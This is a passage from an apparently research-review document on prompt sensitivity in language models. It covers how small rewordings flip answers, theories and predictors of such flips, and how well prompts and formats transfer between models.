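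Agreement between answers can also hide a problem. In an example from Bao and colleagues, Qwen3 8B got a simple algebra problem wrong in its original wording and right in all seven altered versions. The inconsistency score was zero because it compares only the altered versions. A developer who uses rewordings to find fragile questions should therefore include the prompt already in use. Answers that are wrong under every wording will not appear on a list of fragile questions, however the developer makes it. The developer can find them only by checking against known answers.

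## What theories of prompt sensitivity explain and where prediction stops

Knowing which questions a model is uncertain about shows which answers an edit could easily change, but not which edits will change them. A theory of prompt sensitivity would have to predict, from the edit itself, how far and in which direction the model's preference will move. Researchers have proposed several accounts of what happens inside a model when its prompt changes, and some come much closer to such a prediction than others.

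### The condition for a flip

If the model's preferred answer and the runner-up have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the margin between them is ln 0.55 − ln 0.45 = 0.20. At 0.95 and 0.05, it is 2.94. An edit changes the margin *m* by some amount Δ*m*, and the answer flips when

*m* + Δ*m* < 0.

An edit flips the answer only if it lowers the margin by more than the margin's starting value. A reduction of 0.25 would therefore flip the answer when the two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, but not when they are 0.95 and 0.05.

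When a question has four options, the condition applies to each of the three the model didn't choose, because an edit can make an option win even if it started well behind the runner-up. In a long answer, the condition applies at every token.

This condition is exact for a model that always picks the most probable token, but it only restates what a flip is. A developer can measure *m* by running the original prompt, but Δ*m* depends on the new prompt. A theory is therefore useful for forecasting only if it gives Δ*m* with less computation than running the new prompt would take.

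### A limit on how far the answer can move

Yang Liu and Chenhui Chu, in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derive a limit on the change. They treat the part of the model after a given layer as a function that takes a hidden state *h* and returns the log probability of an answer. The gradient of this function, written ∇, is a list with one number for each entry of the hidden state, giving the rate at which the log probability rises as that entry rises. If an edit shifts the hidden state by a small amount Δ*h*, then

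Δ log *p* ≈ ∇ · Δ*h*,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with a straight line near the starting point. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result about such products, then limits the size of the change:

|∇ · Δ*h*| ≤ ‖∇‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖,

where the double bars mean length. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the shift has length 1, so the limit is 5. A shift of (0.6, 0.8) points the same way as the gradient and raises the log probability by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The opposite shift lowers it by 5. A shift of (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the gradient, changes it by 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

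Strictly, this is a limit on the straight-line estimate. The true change can exceed it if the function curves sharply.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in eleven open models, using the 12 templates of Zhuo and colleagues as equivalent prompts. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts rose from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank across the layers, but the product of the two factors still rose. They contrast this with an image classifier, in which most layers brought pictures of the same class closer together. They conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart, so the prompts need not produce the same probabilities.

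The contrast with the image classifier is less clear than it looks. The image comparison used vectors rescaled to length 1, which can be at most 2 apart. The distance of 70 must therefore come from vectors that were not rescaled. If hidden states get longer from layer to layer, the distance between two of them will grow even if they still point in nearly the same direction.

A steering test gives better evidence that the distance matters. Liu and Chu ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at one layer with the hidden state from an equivalent prompt, and let the remaining layers run. For Qwen1.5 4B on ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer originally differed between the two prompts by 2.49 on average, a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the gap to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of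 the way through to 0.73. The gap shrank in all eleven models.

The gap did not shrink to zero, probably because the swap replaced the hidden state at only one position in the prompt and later layers still used the others. Part of the original gap may also have little to do with which answer the model gives. Several of the templates stop after the last option without asking for a letter, so a model may start its reply with some other word. This lowers the probability of the correct letter even if the model would go on to give it.

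In most cases, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by surface edits such as extra spaces and changed capitals, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. This order agrees with the finding of Romanou and colleagues that typos and similar edits reduce accuracy more than paraphrases do.

Liu and Chu also report that, within each model family, models with a larger limit were more sensitive to the prompt. But each family had only two or three models, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and Liu and Chu name their theory's straight-line approximation as a further limitation.

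### Why a limit is not a forecast

The same reasoning applies to the margin. If *g* is the gradient of the margin and θ is the angle between *g* and the shift, then

Δ*m* ≈ ‖*g*‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖ × cos θ.

Suppose the two lengths multiply to 5 and the margin is 0.20. A cosine of −0.05 changes the margin by −0.25 and flips the answer, while a cosine of +0.05 raises the margin to 0.45. Both angles are within three degrees of a right angle, and the limit is 5 in both cases. The limit can rule out a flip only if it is smaller than the margin, and only as far as the straight-line estimate holds.

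With a margin of 2.94, the answer would flip only if the cosine were below about −0.59. Confident answers therefore flip less often, and the model's uncertainty partly predicts which answers will change, but it does not determine the direction.

The developer can calculate the gradient from the original prompt alone. But the shift is the new hidden state minus the old one, so the developer can't calculate it without running the new prompt at least up to that layer.

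The limit does help explain why models are sensitive on average and why typos tend to do more harm than paraphrases. Explaining average sensitivity is useful for choosing or training a model. Diagnosing a flip after it happens means finding where in the model the two runs diverged, which may help someone repair the model. Predicting a flip means saying beforehand that a particular edit will change a particular answer. Most published theory explains average sensitivity or diagnoses flips, although its wording often suggests prediction.

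### Interactions and average sensitivity

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains sensitivity through interactions between words. An interaction is the part of the model's score for an answer that appears only when all the words in a set are present. The paper's example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. Neither word has that meaning alone.

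To measure interactions, they hide words and record how the score changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score for the answer "beginner" is 0 when both words are hidden, 0.1 with only "green" visible, 0.2 with only "hand" visible, and 1.5 with both. The interaction between the two words is

1.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.2.

The interactions add up exactly to the model's score by definition, so their sum isn't evidence that the model computes its answer this way. It is more informative that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions alone reproduced the score closely.

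In one case, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made a model switch from the right option to a wrong one on a question about which animal does not lay eggs. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and the correct option, "dogs", fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

Qin and colleagues turned this into a sensitivity score, the average relative difference between the large interactions under two templates. The score is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction reverses sign. Across 50 open models, it ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5 72B Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral 7B v0.3. Even a score of 1.27 would mean a large change, equivalent to every interaction being about 4.5 times as large under one template as under the other.

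Four factors lowered the score: training to follow instructions, larger model size, solved examples in the prompt, and a dense design, in which every part of the model processes every token (a mixture of experts sends each token through only some parts). The first solved example usually lowered the score most. All four worked mainly by stabilizing interactions among a few words, which were already the most stable. Interactions among many words stayed almost as unstable as before.

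A developer can use these findings to choose a model or decide whether to add an example, but they are averages, and individual cases can show the opposite effect. For example, in tests by Romanou and colleagues, paraphrasing lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy only when the prompt contained solved examples.

Interactions are also poor predictors of whether a particular prompt change will flip the answer, because most of the large ones were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. When the answer flipped, about half of the large interactions reversed sign and only 3% to 7% stayed similar. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to process the new template with every combination of visible and hidden words. A prompt with 10 variable words has 1,024 combinations, and one with 20 has over a million.

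### Diagnosing a flip afterwards

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, looked for where in a model a flip begins. They altered 677 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark by either replacing the characters' names or reformatting the numbers, for example changing "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original problem but failed the altered version. The flip rates were 45.1% for Mistral 7B, 33.5% for Llama 3 8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5 7B.

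These rates look too high, at least for Mistral. They are shares of all the pairs, and Mistral's was 63.1% for rewritten numbers. If that figure counts only changes from right to wrong, Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of those problems in their original form. But *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured an accuracy of 39.7% on the same benchmark for a later version of Mistral 7B. Different prompts or an easier selection of problems might explain the gap, but the rates may also include other kinds of changes.

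Han and colleagues reran the altered problem for 60 flips per model, replacing the hidden states of the tokens that differed with those from the original run, one layer at a time. If this restored the right answer, they localised the failure to that layer. This worked for 43 of the 60 flips in Llama 3, three in Mistral and none in Qwen. The three models are similar in size but failed in different ways, so an explanation worked out on one may not apply to another.

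Flips were hard to correct even when their location was known. The best method corrected 12.2% of Llama 3's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. This order is consistent with localised failures being easier to fix, but there was only one model of each kind, so something else about Llama 3 could explain its higher rate.

Han and colleagues also tested how well internal measurements separate flips from stable answers. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen flip gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stable case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For their main measure, they work out what the model would predict if it stopped at each layer, compare these predictions for the two versions of the problem, and calculate how often the difference grows from one layer to the next. The AUC for this measure was 0.679 for Mistral,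 0.593 for Llama 3 and 0.560 for Qwen.

Even the best of these is modest, and it isn't a forecast, because the measure compares the two runs through the last layer, by which point the model has already produced its prediction for the altered problem.

### What the tokens reveal beforehand

A new prompt's token sequence can be computed without running the model, and for typos it helps somewhat to predict whether the answer will change. Zhu and colleagues altered 5% to 30% of the words in questions from four benchmarks, by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. They then measured how badly each edit broke familiar words into unusual fragments. Among 4,160 cases that a model had first answered correctly, one standard deviation more fragmentation multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 1.93. Filler such as "um" made prompts longer but hardly affected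 accuracy.

Errors that break words into more fragments don't always lower accuracy more. In a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B on GSM8K, Zhu and colleagues imitated the errors of text-scanning software, which confuses characters that look alike. These errors broke up words more than swapped letters did, but accuracy fell only from 95% to 91%, compared with 79% for swapped letters. They attribute this to the model having often seen the fragments from scanning errors in training.

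They also replaced words with others that sound the same. This caused no fragmentation and accuracy stayed about the same, so they conclude that fragmentation is necessary for harm. That may hold for average accuracy, but it doesn't follow for individual answers. Tran's swaps of easily confused words changed many answers but barely changed average accuracy. Tran makes no claim about which surface property causes the harm.

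The strongest predictor of a flip in the study was which part of the text was damaged. On GSM8K, 77% of previously correct answers flipped when a letter swap hit a number, compared with 33% when it hit only other words. Once this was known, the amount of damaged text did not reliably improve the prediction. But swapping two digits usually changes the problem. If 48 becomes 84, the correct answer changes too, and a model that gives a different answer can be right. So the clearest rule for predicting flips from the text mostly applies to edits that change the meaning.

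In a further experiment, Zhu and colleagues damaged either the part of a problem needed for the solution or an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the needed part was damaged and by 2.5 points when the irrelevant sentence was. This gives developers a reason to pay more attention to typos in essential information than to typos elsewhere, but it doesn't identify which typos in essential information will change an answer.

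### Predicting a flip partway through the computation

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the margin account. They took 399 MMLU questions that Qwen3 32B answered correctly and gave the model six rewritten versions of each, some with distracting text and others with rearranged sentences. The model answered 193 of the 2,394 rewrites incorrectly.

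They first tried the straight-line estimate. They used the gradient and the shift at layer 32 of 64 to estimate how much each rewrite would reduce the margin, then divided this by the original margin. The AUC was 0.683, compared with 0.869 for ranking the questions by their original margin alone. The estimated loss almost never exceeded the margin, so the formula, taken literally, predicted almost no flips.

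Hu and colleagues then replaced the formula with a predictor fitted to three measurements: the original margin, the distance between the two hidden states at one layer, and the factor by which that distance had grown by a later layer. They tested it on questions and types of rewrite they had not used for fitting. The table shows its accuracy by how far the rewritten prompt had gone through the model.

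| Information used | Layers run on the rewritten prompt | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original margin only | 0 of 64 | 0.869 |
| Margin, distance and growth | 48 of 64 | 0.877 |
| Margin, distance and growth | 50 of 64 | 0.906 |
| Margin, distance and growth | 52 of 64 | 0.923 |
| Margin, distance and growth | 54 of 64 | 0.953 |
| Margin, distance and growth | 56 of 64 | 0.916 |

The first three quarters of the computation added almost no information beyond the original margin, and most of the improvement came in the next six layers. The best figure is probably a little too high, because Hu and colleagues chose layer 54 using the same questions. For Gemma 4 31B, the AUC rose from 0.787 with the margin alone to 0.910 with measurements up to layer 45 of 60.

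Because flips were rare, a predictor with an AUC of 0.95 could still give mostly false warnings. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 rewrites cause a flip, and that the predictor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It would flag 72 real flips and 92 stable answers.

The predictor did less well on new material. When Hu and colleagues applied it to rewritten questions from ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, its AUC for Qwen was 0.926, below the 0.956 of the original margin alone. It also overestimated the average risk of a flip, predicting 10.0% when only 2.5% of the answers flipped. A version that used the later distance instead of the growth reached 0.978, but Hu and colleagues devised it after seeing the first result, and the data included only 15 flips.

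The measurements did much better than earlier methods at telling good wordings from bad ones. For 92 of the MMLU questions, some rewrites flipped the answer and others did not. The original margin is the same for every rewrite of a question, so it can't distinguish between them. Given one rewrite of each kind, distance and growth together identified the harmful one 81% of the time, while the type of rewrite alone did so 62% of the time. In tests by Cao and colleagues, models given only the text were right between 50% and 59% of the time. The tasks and models differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the hidden states contain information about the wording that nobody has yet extracted from the text.

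### How much depends on direction

Distance and growth measure the size of a shift, and the cosine example suggests that size alone cannot determine whether an answer flips. Hu and colleagues confirmed this by editing hidden states. For 72 flips in Qwen, they moved the hidden state at layer 54 halfway back towards that of the original prompt, which restored the right answer in 51% of cases. Moves of the same size in random directions restored it in 3%.

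In another experiment, they paired a harmful and a harmless rewrite of the same question. They replaced the sideways direction of the harmful rewrite's shift with that of the harmless one's, keeping the shift's distance and growth the same. This corrected 33 of 44 flips (75%), compared with about 39% for random directions that altered the hidden state by the same amount. The reverse exchange made 34% of the harmless rewrites fail, compared with about 1% for random directions. Two rewrites can therefore have the same distance and growth but produce different answers.

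Including direction made the ranking almost perfect, but only late in the computation. In a later test on 601 ReClor rewrites, Hu and colleagues added the straight-line estimate at layer 54 to the other measurements, and the AUC rose from 0.974 to 1.000. That figure is imprecise because only 14 answers flipped. The same approach had failed at layer 32, and by layer 54 the model had only ten layers left to run. The predictor also used the correct answers, which a developer has for a test set but not for live questions.

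The same test indicates that, at this depth, ignoring the rest of the prompt caused more error than ignoring curvature. Rewriting a question moved the margin up or down by an average of 1.15. When Hu and colleagues put only the final position's hidden state from the rewritten prompt into the original run, the resulting change differed from the true change by an average of 0.39. The straight-line estimate of that swap's effect was off by only 0.18.

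The harmful direction also depends on details unrelated to the rewording, such as the order of the answer options. Hu and colleagues tested rewrites of new ReClor questions with the options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a flip in at least one order, 28 did so in only one and none did so in all four. In most of these cases, a developer who had recorded that a rewording breaks a question would have found the record wrong after rotating the options.

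### Whether a usable theory may yet come

No known method reliably predicts from the text which prompt changes will alter a model's answer, but nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. Arguments about whether one could exist are therefore inferences from partial results.

The best reason for optimism about prediction is that some regularities carry over from one type of rewrite to another. Hu and colleagues' predictor worked on types it had not been fitted to. A forecast based on the first pass could also save a good deal of computation when answers are long, because a model reads a 300-token prompt in one pass but needs about 2,000 more passes to write a 2,000-token solution. The evidence for this use is thin, because Hu and colleagues predicted single-letter answers and the measure in *Fragile Reasoning* did poorly on written solutions.

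Models can also learn to predict the effects of edits to some extent. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, described an edit to a prompt and asked models whether it would change their own answers. Overall, current models did somewhat better than a rule that always gives the most common response, but they made simple mistakes. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a short misleading statement would not change their answers to a mathematics problem. It changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten.

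Reinforcement learning improved the overall scores of three open models on this and related tasks. The models had no consistent advantage in predicting themselves, and a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model could. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the skill may not come from privileged access to a model's own workings. If so, an outside program might learn it too. However, many of their edits changed the prompt's meaning, and the effects of such edits are probably easier to predict than those of a moved comma.

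The case for simply running the model is that the information useful for prediction appears late. For a one-letter answer, the best predictor for Qwen needs 54 of the 64 layers, or 84% of the computation, and the remaining ten layers give the answer itself. Without running the new prompt, a developer can get only an average tendency or the original margin, and neither gives the direction of the change. The scores of neighbouring formats don't give it either, since scores often don't change steadily from one format to the next. When two answers are almost tied, the result can even depend on how the service groups requests, so no theory of wording could predict more than a probability.

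Running the model is therefore the quickest way to learn how any edit the developer can write down affects the answer, at least when the replies are short. It doesn't directly show the effect of edits nobody has thought of, such as future users' typos. A theory that made predictions from the text would be most useful for those edits, because it could cover prompts that do not exist yet.

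## Moving a prompt to a different model

Some of what a developer learns by thoroughly testing a prompt on one model may no longer apply after a switch to another company's model or to a cheaper one. A prompt or format transfers if it does well on both models. Findings differ on how often this happens, partly because studies measure transfer differently and partly because they test different things, from a single colon to a page of advice.

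### Measures of transfer and their chance levels

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has tried four formats on two models:

| Format | Accuracy on model A | Accuracy on model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 71% |
| 2 | 76% | 78% |
| 3 | 70% | 74% |
| 4 | 61% | 60% |

One measure is how often the models agree on which of two formats is better. Here they agree on four of the six pairs of formats, or 67%. Models with unrelated preferences would agree on 50% on average.

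Another measure, intersection over union, divides the number of formats in both models' best sets by the number in at least one. Model A's best two formats are 1 and 2, and model B's are 2 and 3, so the overlap is 1/3, or 0.33. Two random pairs of formats would have an average overlap of 0.39. The models' overlap is therefore slightly below chance, although they agree on two thirds of the comparisons.

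A developer may care most about the gain after the move. Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, define it as

Δ<sub>*B*←*A*</sub> = *p*<sub>*B*←*A*</sub> − *p*<sub>*B*</sub>,

where *p*<sub>*B*←*A*</sub> is model B's success rate with the prompt developed on model A, and *p*<sub>*B*</sub> is its success rate with the original prompt. If the developer started with format 3 and switched to format 1 because of the results on model A, the gain is 10 points on A and −3 on B. If prompts had no effect at all, chance errors would still make about half of all moves look like gains. A poor starting prompt also makes gains easy, because almost any sensible addition may help.

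The chance level for overlap depends on how many formats a study tests and how many it counts as best. If we list the ten best of 30 formats for each of two unrelated models, the lists share 10 × 10/30 ≈ 3.3 formats on average. Together they contain about 16.7 different formats, so the overlap is about 3.3/16.7 = 0.2. The chance level falls as the number of formats tested grows. Gonen and colleagues found that OPT and Bloom shared 3.1 of their ten most accurate prompts, while chance would produce about one at most with 100 or more prompts to choose from.

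Measurement errors can make transfer look weaker than it is. Suppose formats have the same true ranking on two models, but each model's test puts two formats in the right order only 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the tests are both right or both wrong 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Agreement of 68% could therefore be consistent with perfect transfer.

### Early studies of formats

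The first large comparisons found that a prompt format's advantage on one model often didn't carry over to another. Sclar and colleagues tested pairs of formats on different models. The same format was better on both LLaMA 2 7B and 13B in 57.5% of pairs, and on both LLaMA 2 7B and Falcon 7B in 55.9%. For Falcon 7B and a version of it trained to follow instructions, the figure was 61.1%. A developer who chose the better format on one model and assumed it was also better on the other would have been wrong about two times in five.

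The prompt format can also change which model scores higher. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA 2 13B and 70B and found that when one model won by at least 2 points under one format, the other won by at least 2 points under a different format 14% of the time. Both results were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals. A developer who compares an old model with a possible replacement, using a format tuned on the old one, may therefore choose the wrong model.

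Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, compared 19 models on four classification datasets. Their templates had four parts: the text around the input, the text around the answer, the separator between the two, and the separator between solved examples. They ran 30 random templates on every model and counted a template as transferring between two models if it was among the ten best on both. They chose ten because the tenth-best template still reached about 90% of the best one's score, although scores fell faster on two of the datasets.

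The overlap exceeded 0.5 for only a few pairs of models on each dataset, and models of the same family did not reliably agree either. To exceed 0.5, two models must share at least seven of their ten best templates. Chance alone would produce this in about 0.5% of cases, or roughly one of the 171 possible pairs of 19 models. Two models that shared five or six templates would also agree more than chance predicts, but their overlap would be below 0.5. The result is good evidence against reliable transfer, but it does not rule out partial transfer.

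Rank correlations across all 30 templates support the same conclusion. They were generally higher than the overlaps, even though their chance level is 0 rather than 0.2. A rank correlation can be high merely because the same templates do badly on both models, so Voronov and colleagues prefer overlap. That objection is fair for someone looking for the best template, but a developer who mainly wants to avoid a bad one would find such a correlation useful.

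Part of the failure may have little to do with changing models. When Voronov and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only how they calculated its answer from the probabilities, the ten best templates under two methods had an average overlap of 0.23 to 0.54, depending on the dataset and the methods. Adding more solved examples could also change the ranking. If a ranking changes this much on one model, it is unlikely to stay the same on another. All these methods also scored answers by label probabilities, which can exaggerate format effects.

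Individual parts of a template didn't transfer either. Writing the answer as "It was" followed by the label was, on average, the best answer wording for Llama 2 70B but among the worst for Falcon 40B. Parts also combined unpredictably. Falcon 40B's best template used "sentiment:" before the answer, even though that was one of its worst answer wordings on average. Voronov and colleagues also cite 2022 work by Yao Lu and others in which good orders of solved examples did not transfer even between models of the same family.

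### When the best format becomes the worst

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested larger layout changes. It compared the same instructions written in plain text, Markdown (with headings and bullet points), and YAML and JSON, two formats that programs use to store data. The models were two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4. For each model and test, the paper counted a format among the best if its score did not differ significantly from the top score.

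The overlap between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 series was often below 0.2, while closely related versions had overlaps above 0.7. These figures are not comparable with those of Voronov and colleagues because the chance level is different. With four formats, random overlap averages 0.25 if each model has one best format and 0.39 if each has two. On a single test with four formats, the only possible overlap below 0.2 is zero, which means the two models had no best format in common.

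The best and worst formats are more informative than the overlap. The table lists them for one GPT-3.5 Turbo version and GPT-4 Turbo, with each test's own score out of 100.

| Test | GPT-3.5: best | GPT-3.5: worst | GPT-4 Turbo: best | GPT-4 Turbo: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | JSON, 59.7 | Markdown, 50.0 | Markdown, 81.2 | JSON, 73.9 |
| Finding names in financial texts | Plain, 37.2 | YAML, 24.6 | YAML, 53.8 | Plain, 49.3 |
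| Writing a function to match examples | Plain, 15.9 | Markdown, 5.2 | Markdown, 20.7 | Plain, 20.1 |
| Writing Python programs | JSON, 59.8 | Plain, 40.2 | Markdown, 86.6 | Plain, 82.9 |
| Translating Java to C# | JSON, 78.4 | Plain, 66.5 | Markdown, 77.0 | Plain, 68.2 |
| Translating C# to Java | JSON, 77.5 | Plain, 68.8 | JSON, 83.1 | Plain, 68.1 |
| Translating Java to Python | YAML, 69.8 | Plain, 63.0 | JSON, 72.4 | Plain, 63.9 |

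On the first three tests, each model's best format was the other's worst, although GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the third hardly differed between formats. On the other four, both models did worst with plain text, but they had the same best format on only one. By chance, the models would share a best format on fewer than two of the seven tests, and the same is true of the worst format. Advice about which format to avoid may therefore transfer better than advice about which to use, at least for most tasks where the model writes code.

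A move can also go badly when the new model is stronger. On the test of writing Python programs, GPT-3.5 did best with a JSON prompt, scoring 59.8. The other GPT-4 version in the study scored 76.2 with plain text but only 22.0 with JSON. When He and colleagues read its replies, they found that it usually wrote out its reasoning and then stopped before producing the program. Reading a few replies would have revealed the problem, but there was no sign of it in the GPT-3.5 results.

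### Evidence that prompts do transfer

An earlier study, Schick and Schütze's *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (2021), found much stronger agreement between models. They wrote 23 prompts for each of three classification tasks and tested them on two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, older language models that fill in a blank in a text. The rank correlation between the results of different models and sizes was at least 0.7 in all but one case. For scores with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.7 means agreement on about 75% of pairs of prompts, compared with the 56% to 61% that Sclar and colleagues found.

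The difference probably comes from the prompts. Schick and Schütze used four groups: a blank alone, a blank with punctuation, a short prompt of usually no more than three words, and a full question followed by "Answer:". With very few exceptions, each group did better than the one before it on every model. Some of the prompts described the task and others did not, and that alone can produce a high correlation. If four groups of equal size always finished in the same order, the rank correlation would average about 0.94 even if the order within each group were random. The result is therefore strong evidence that informative prompts beat uninformative ones across models, but weak evidence about two equally informative prompts.

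Schick and Schütze also trained each model on 10 or 100 labelled examples in the prompt's format before testing it. This training may have let the models adapt to unfamiliar layouts, and a developer who only sends prompts to a finished model can't train it this way.

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) started with a one-sentence instruction to find the best chess move and used six automatic methods to improve it for each of eight models. The methods added chess advice, examples of solved puzzles, formatting instructions or a persona. The researchers then took the best prompt for each of seven models and gave it unchanged to the other seven models. (The eighth model's best prompt was the original instruction, so it only received prompts.) Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised average accuracy on 559 test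 puzzles, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged.

If the prompts had no effect, about 24 of the 47 changes would be gains, so the 31 observed gains suggest some transfer. But much of the surplus comes from the prompt developed for Jev 1.13, a service that picks from the legal moves without writing text. That prompt helped all seven other models. Without it, the count is 24 gains and 16 losses, which chance could easily produce. The gains from Jev's prompt ranged from 0.18 points, or one puzzle in 559, to 3.10 points. The largest gain took DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% that the best method averaged when it worked on DeepSeek directly.

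A prompt that greatly improved one model's accuracy could still lower another's. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite benefited most from prompt optimization, gaining an average of 7.6 points under the best method, but its prompt lowered the accuracy of five of the seven other models. The original gains are probably somewhat exaggerated, because Lesort and colleagues chose each prompt for its highest score in a single run on the same test puzzles. That makes the loss from moving a prompt look larger than it is, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell below what the models achieved with the one-sentence instruction.

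Two other studies from 2026 also found that transfer depends on the models involved. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened a solved example in a prompt that asks a model to turn programming requests into numbered conditions and logical formulas. A program deleted pieces of the example and kept a deletion only if the model still gave the same formulas for two test inputs. On average, it removed 65% of the characters. Shortened prompts from some of the six open models also worked on the others, and some models could use shortened prompts from most of the others. Because the program checked only two inputs, a shortened prompt may lack something that other inputs need.

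Faisal and colleagues tested whether advice drawn from one small model's answers would help other small models. They collected programming tasks on which the first model's answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when it reasoned first. A larger model then summarized the lessons as short instructions, such as checking the type of each value before predicting what a program will do. The researchers gave these instructions to the other models and tested them on tasks that had not been used to write the advice, which avoids the selection problem in the chess study. The advice helped the new models in some cases, but not consistently.

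### Whether content transfers and formatting does not

It would explain most of these results if useful content transfers between models and arbitrary formatting does not. Advice to look at forcing moves first is about chess, so it might help any model that can act on it. Nothing about a classification task makes a colon better than a dash, so if a model does better with one of them, the difference probably comes from the details of its training and may not appear in another model.

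The contrast between the results of Sclar and colleagues and those of Schick and Schütze fits this well. The finding by Cao and colleagues also fits, because their paraphrases of the same request had the same content but ranked quite differently from one model to another.

Deleting a sentence from a prompt also affects different models in only partly similar ways. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about a passage, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how the balance between "yes" and "no" shifted. They compared the shifts in each pair of models using *r*², the share of the variation in one model's shifts that a straight-line relation to the other's can account for. The median was 0.45, above the 0.18 from shuffling the shifts but well below the 0.91 or more from repeating the measurements.

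When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words, the median fell to 0.17. The importance of a sentence was thus moderately similar across models, but the importance of a word was much less so. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between models in how irrelevant text affected individual questions. One model's reaction seems to predict another's better when a change affects the information in the prompt more, although the three experiments also differ in other ways.

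Even for whole sentences, prediction works mainly when one sentence strongly supports the predicting model's own answer. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. The guess was right 82% of the time in the third of prompts where a single sentence supported Qwen's answer most strongly. On those prompts, a random guess was right 29% of the time and a count of shared words 63%. On the remaining prompts, Qwen's guess was right 47% of the time.

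Other results fit this explanation less well. Solved chess puzzles are content, but they did not transfer reliably. Flash Lite's best method produced prompts that averaged 78% examples and 22% chess advice, with no extra formatting instructions. If the prompt that harmed five other models was typical of these prompts, formatting can't explain the harm. Examples can even harm the model they come from. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 31.7% to 23.2% when one of the methods added puzzles that Luna had solved.

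Jev's prompt, by contrast, fits the explanation. Jev can't make an illegal move or a formatting mistake, so changing its prompt could raise its score only by improving its choice of moves. A prompt improved this way is more likely to contain advice that helps other models. For models that write their answers, part of the gain from a prompt change may come from fewer formatting mistakes, which another model may not make anyway.

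The line between content and formatting is also not always clear. The shortened prompts of Alfageeh and colleagues kept mostly labels, numbered conditions and logical formulas, and lost the explanations in ordinary language. The task was to write in a particular notation, so the models needed the notation itself. Similarly, headings or brackets in a long prompt may help a model distinguish the instructions from the material it has to work on. That could be why both GPT models in the table did worst with plain text on four of the five tests of writing or translating programs. But on the fifth, writing a function to match examples, GPT-3.5 did best with plain text.

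A better version of the explanation is therefore that content transfers when the new model needs it and can use it. This is plausible but less useful for forecasting, because the developer has to know what the new model lacks. Lesort and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts from small models helped larger ones and prompts from large models harmed smaller ones, but their own results fit that pattern in only a few cases.

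Comparing the studies cannot settle the matter either. Those with the weakest transfer used small formatting changes and mostly older models, and they often scored answers by probabilities. Any of these could lower the agreement. A direct test would vary both the advice and the layout on the same models and questions, then compare how well each kind of preference transfers. Calculating correlations within each of the four groups in Schick and Schütze's data would be a start, because it would exclude the large differences in information between groups.

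For now, a developer has more reason to keep the prompt's instructions and background information than its separators, option markers or order of examples. Solved examples are worth checking separately, since they may have been chosen to suit the old model. Running the new model with a minimal prompt for comparison also helps, because a prompt that lowers the new model's accuracy could otherwise go unnoticed if the new model is stronger than the old one.

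### Translating a prompt for another model

*PromptBridge* (2025) attempts to translate prompts between models instead of copying them. For each of a small set of practice tasks, it finds a good prompt for the old model and one for the new model through repeated testing and revision. It then uses these pairs to describe how prompts for the two models should differ. To adapt a developer's prompt for another task, the system applies these differences without another search.

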